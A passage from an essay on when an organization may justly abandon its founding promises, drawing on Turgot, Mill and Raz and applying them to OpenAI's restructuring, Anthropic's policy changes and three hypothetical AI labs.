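None of this means an organization should keep its founding terms forever. In 1757 the French economist Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot argued in the *Encyclopédie* that founders can't foresee what later generations will need, and that governments may redirect or abolish old foundations. If everyone who had ever lived had a tomb, he wrote, people would have to knock down the tombs to find land to farm.

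John Stuart Mill took the same side in his 1869 essay "Endowments". He called it a superstition that someone who owned a piece of land 500 years earlier could decide how it was used for as long as Britain lasted. He thought the state should be able to change an endowment's purpose entirely after a certain period.

Mill's argument supports a young organization less than this suggests. He thought the founder's wishes should stand for as long as a person could reasonably be expected to foresee, and he mentioned half a century or a century as possible limits. He thought setting them aside sooner was usually "an offence both against liberty and against property", even if the money could do more good elsewhere, because the donor hadn't given it for general uses. OpenAI replaced its original purpose clause in less than five years, when most of its founders and donors were still alive and could have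 been consulted.

Mill also argued that the state, not the people managing an endowment, should have the power to change it. He wanted the new purpose to be permanent, so that a government short of money wouldn't be tempted to spend the funds on current bills. His argument supports the attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring much better than it supports a board that wants to act alone.

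People who dislike a founder's purpose, or who want to use the money, have always had a motive to conclude that the founder's wishes are out of date. By Mill's time, attacks on perpetual endowments had long been a standard theme of anti-Catholic writing, according to the blog post *Perpetual Foundations* (2020). This doesn't refute Turgot or Mill, but it is a reason for caution about who makes the argument.

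An AI company could reasonably reply that Mill's test was how far people can foresee, not a fixed number of years, and that nobody in AI can see 50 years ahead. In 2015 few people predicted what training a leading model would cost ten years later, and in 2023 Anthropic overestimated how clearly tests would show that a model was dangerous. When the facts turn out differently, making an organization follow its old plan exactly can defeat what the donors and employees wanted.

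Some promises are made for the very circumstances that later make them inconvenient. OpenAI's founders announced a lab free from the need to make money, which meant something only if there was money to be made. Anthropic's first policy ruled out using competitors' dangerous models as an excuse. An organization can't call a situation unforeseen if it wrote down in advance how it would act in it. It can say that keeping the promise turned out to be more burdensome or less useful than it expected, but that is a weaker reason, and the organization should state it openly.

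Mill would also have seen some value in keeping an unusual structure in place, because he thought society needed variety in its institutions and that an experiment should continue until people could judge the result. A leading AI lab under real nonprofit control was such an experiment. OpenAI might answer that it had run the experiment for several years and learned that investors wouldn't fund it. Its critics could say that OpenAI was changing the design just as it came under the pressure the design was meant to withstand.

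Organizations, including OpenAI, most often defend a change by saying that they are loyal to the end and not the means. This can be a strong defense, because a charity that insists on distributing the medicine its founder recommended after doctors have found a better one puts the means ahead of its purpose.

But people often ask for a promise about means because they don't want to depend on someone's later judgment about ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his work, the philosopher Joseph Raz thought that a promise gives you a reason to do what you promised and a reason to disregard most considerations against it. If I promise to stay sober so that I can drive you home, I shouldn't reconsider at the party whenever a drink seems like a good idea. Likewise, a lab that promises to pause under certain conditions has agreed not to decide afresh, when those conditions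 arrive, whether pausing would serve humanity.

On Raz's view, a promise excludes most competing reasons but not all, so some exceptions are allowed. A lab may drop a promised means if it has become useless or harmful. A new estimate that some other means would work slightly better is not enough, especially if the people making the estimate will profit from the change. The risk of a self-serving estimate is greater when the purpose is as broad as benefiting humanity.

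### Three imaginary labs

Suppose a lab hires 20 researchers on a Monday, using its pledge to pause as a selling point. On Tuesday the board consults its trustees and publishes a new policy without the pledge, following the old policy's amendment clause exactly. Nearly everyone would still accept that the researchers have a complaint.

If a lab recruits people with a pledge on Monday and drops it on Tuesday, the obvious explanation is that its leaders already knew on Monday what they would do. If instead the board learns something alarming on Tuesday morning and acts on it the same day, nobody has deceived the recruits. They have still turned down other jobs for a pledge that lasted one day, though, and a decent employer would help them leave. If the change comes five years later, they have had five years of what the lab offered them, and most of the complaint is gone.

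The morally important date is therefore when the leaders began seriously considering a change, not when they made it. From then on, every new recruit who hears the old pledge without a warning is in a similar position to the 20. The closest real case is that of anyone who joined Anthropic in 2025 without hearing that its staff were already discussing a new policy.

A second lab asks its 1,000 employees to vote on removing the cap on investors' profits, and 800 vote in favor. The vote is weaker evidence of consent than its margin suggests, because only 100 of the employees joined when the lab was small and promised to keep the cap. The other 900 joined later, many of them for the shares.

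| Group | Voted for | Voted against |
|---|---|---|
| 100 who joined because of the cap | 30 | 70 |
| 900 who joined later | 770 | 130 |
| All staff | 800 | 200 |

Of the people the lab had made the promise to, 70% voted against the change. The later recruits can have a say in how the lab is run, but they can't release it from a promise it made to other people. These recruits also stood to make money from the result. A fast-growing company could get almost any change approved this way by waiting until it had hired enough people who wanted it.

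The vote is still better than a decision by the board alone, because the lab had to explain itself and employees could argue with each other before anything was final. The lab could improve the vote by using a secret ballot and counting the early recruits separately. If most of those recruits agreed, the case for going ahead would be much stronger. Even a unanimous vote wouldn't settle what the lab owes its donors, who weren't asked.

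The founders of a third lab promise to publish every model they build, and researchers join and donors give money because of that promise. The lab then builds a model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Nobody could reasonably insist that the lab publish it. Scanlon's principle allows a promise to be broken when there is a special justification, and even Mill, who was protective of founders, would set their instructions aside to prevent "a clear and positive public mischief".

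Mill limited what such a mischief could justify. He thought, for example, that indiscriminate handouts could harm the people who received them. If a donor had left money for handouts, the state could spend it on a school for the recipients' children, but not on whatever it liked. Similarly, the third lab may keep its dangerous model private, but the danger doesn't give it a reason to stop publishing its harmless models or to sell the private one to the highest bidder. OpenAI's leaders had a good safety argument for publishing less, but that argument didn't justify changing who received the profits.

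The same reasoning applies when a change makes a lab more cautious. Suppose the third lab's leaders decide that nobody should build such models, and close the research program. Employees who joined to build AGI would lose the work they came for, and perhaps a fortune in shares. They would deserve notice and an explanation as much as a safety-minded recruit does when a lab drops a pledge, but they wouldn't have a veto either.

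### What an organization owes after a justified change

If a good reason overrides a promise without canceling it, the organization still has duties to the people it made the promise to. These duties are moral, and the law covers only parts of them. They are strongest toward people the organization encouraged to rely on the old terms.

People can only protect themselves from a change if they hear about it in time. Leaders don't have to announce every idea, since a plan they discuss at one meeting may go nowhere. But once they are drafting a replacement for a pledge, they should stop recruiting with the old version and should tell current candidates that it may change. This is easy to do. Public notice is harder for leaders because it gives opponents time to organize, as they did after OpenAI announced its December 2024 plan. That plan was worse than the one that replaced it, so it was good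 that opponents had time. In an emergency, like the third lab's, leaders may have to give notice afterward.

An organization should explain what has changed since it made the promise and which of its original reasons no longer hold. "The world is different now" isn't enough, because it would justify any change at any time. The organization should also state plainly what it has removed, because a long document about a new approach can be accurate in every sentence and still leave a busy reader unaware that the old pledge is gone.

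**Candor about past statements.** If employees or donors got a stronger impression than the documents supported, leaders should admit it and accept some responsibility, as Karnofsky did over Anthropic's first policy. Denying any reversal implies that people who relied on the old pledge were foolish to believe it. Lawyers may advise against such admissions because a plaintiff could quote them. The risk is real, but an organization can usually describe what it said and what has changed without conceding that it broke a contract.

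When it makes a new commitment, a company that dropped an earlier one because it was free to do so should also explain what would lead it to drop the new one.

At a minimum, an employee who leaves over a change should keep everything she has earned and be free to explain why she left. OpenAI's old exit agreements met neither condition. This minimum does little for recent recruits. At many startups, shares begin to vest only after a year, so someone who resigns after eleven months gets none. If she joined because of a pledge that the lab was already planning to drop, the lab should let her keep some of the shares or pay her while she looks for another job.

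The people most attached to the old mission are the most likely to take a generous exit, and once they leave, the organization may find it easier to move further from that mission. This is a reason to also give employees a say before the change, rather than to make leaving expensive.

**Return or separate use of unspent gifts.** Suppose a donor gave a charity $10 million for open research, and the charity has spent $6 million but now plans to keep its research private. It should offer to spend the remaining $4 million on open research or give it to another charity that will. It may not be allowed to return the money to the donor, because the donor has already had a tax deduction and the assets belong to charity. The court applied the same principle in *Hahnemann* when it let the hospital adopt its new purpose but held the earlier gifts to the old terms.

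This is simple when the money is still in an account, but much harder when the charity has spent it on building something valuable, as OpenAI did with its early donations. The donors' contribution then survives only as part of a company that many other people also paid for. Because the organization can't separate the donors' share, it owes them more care in how it governs the whole company.
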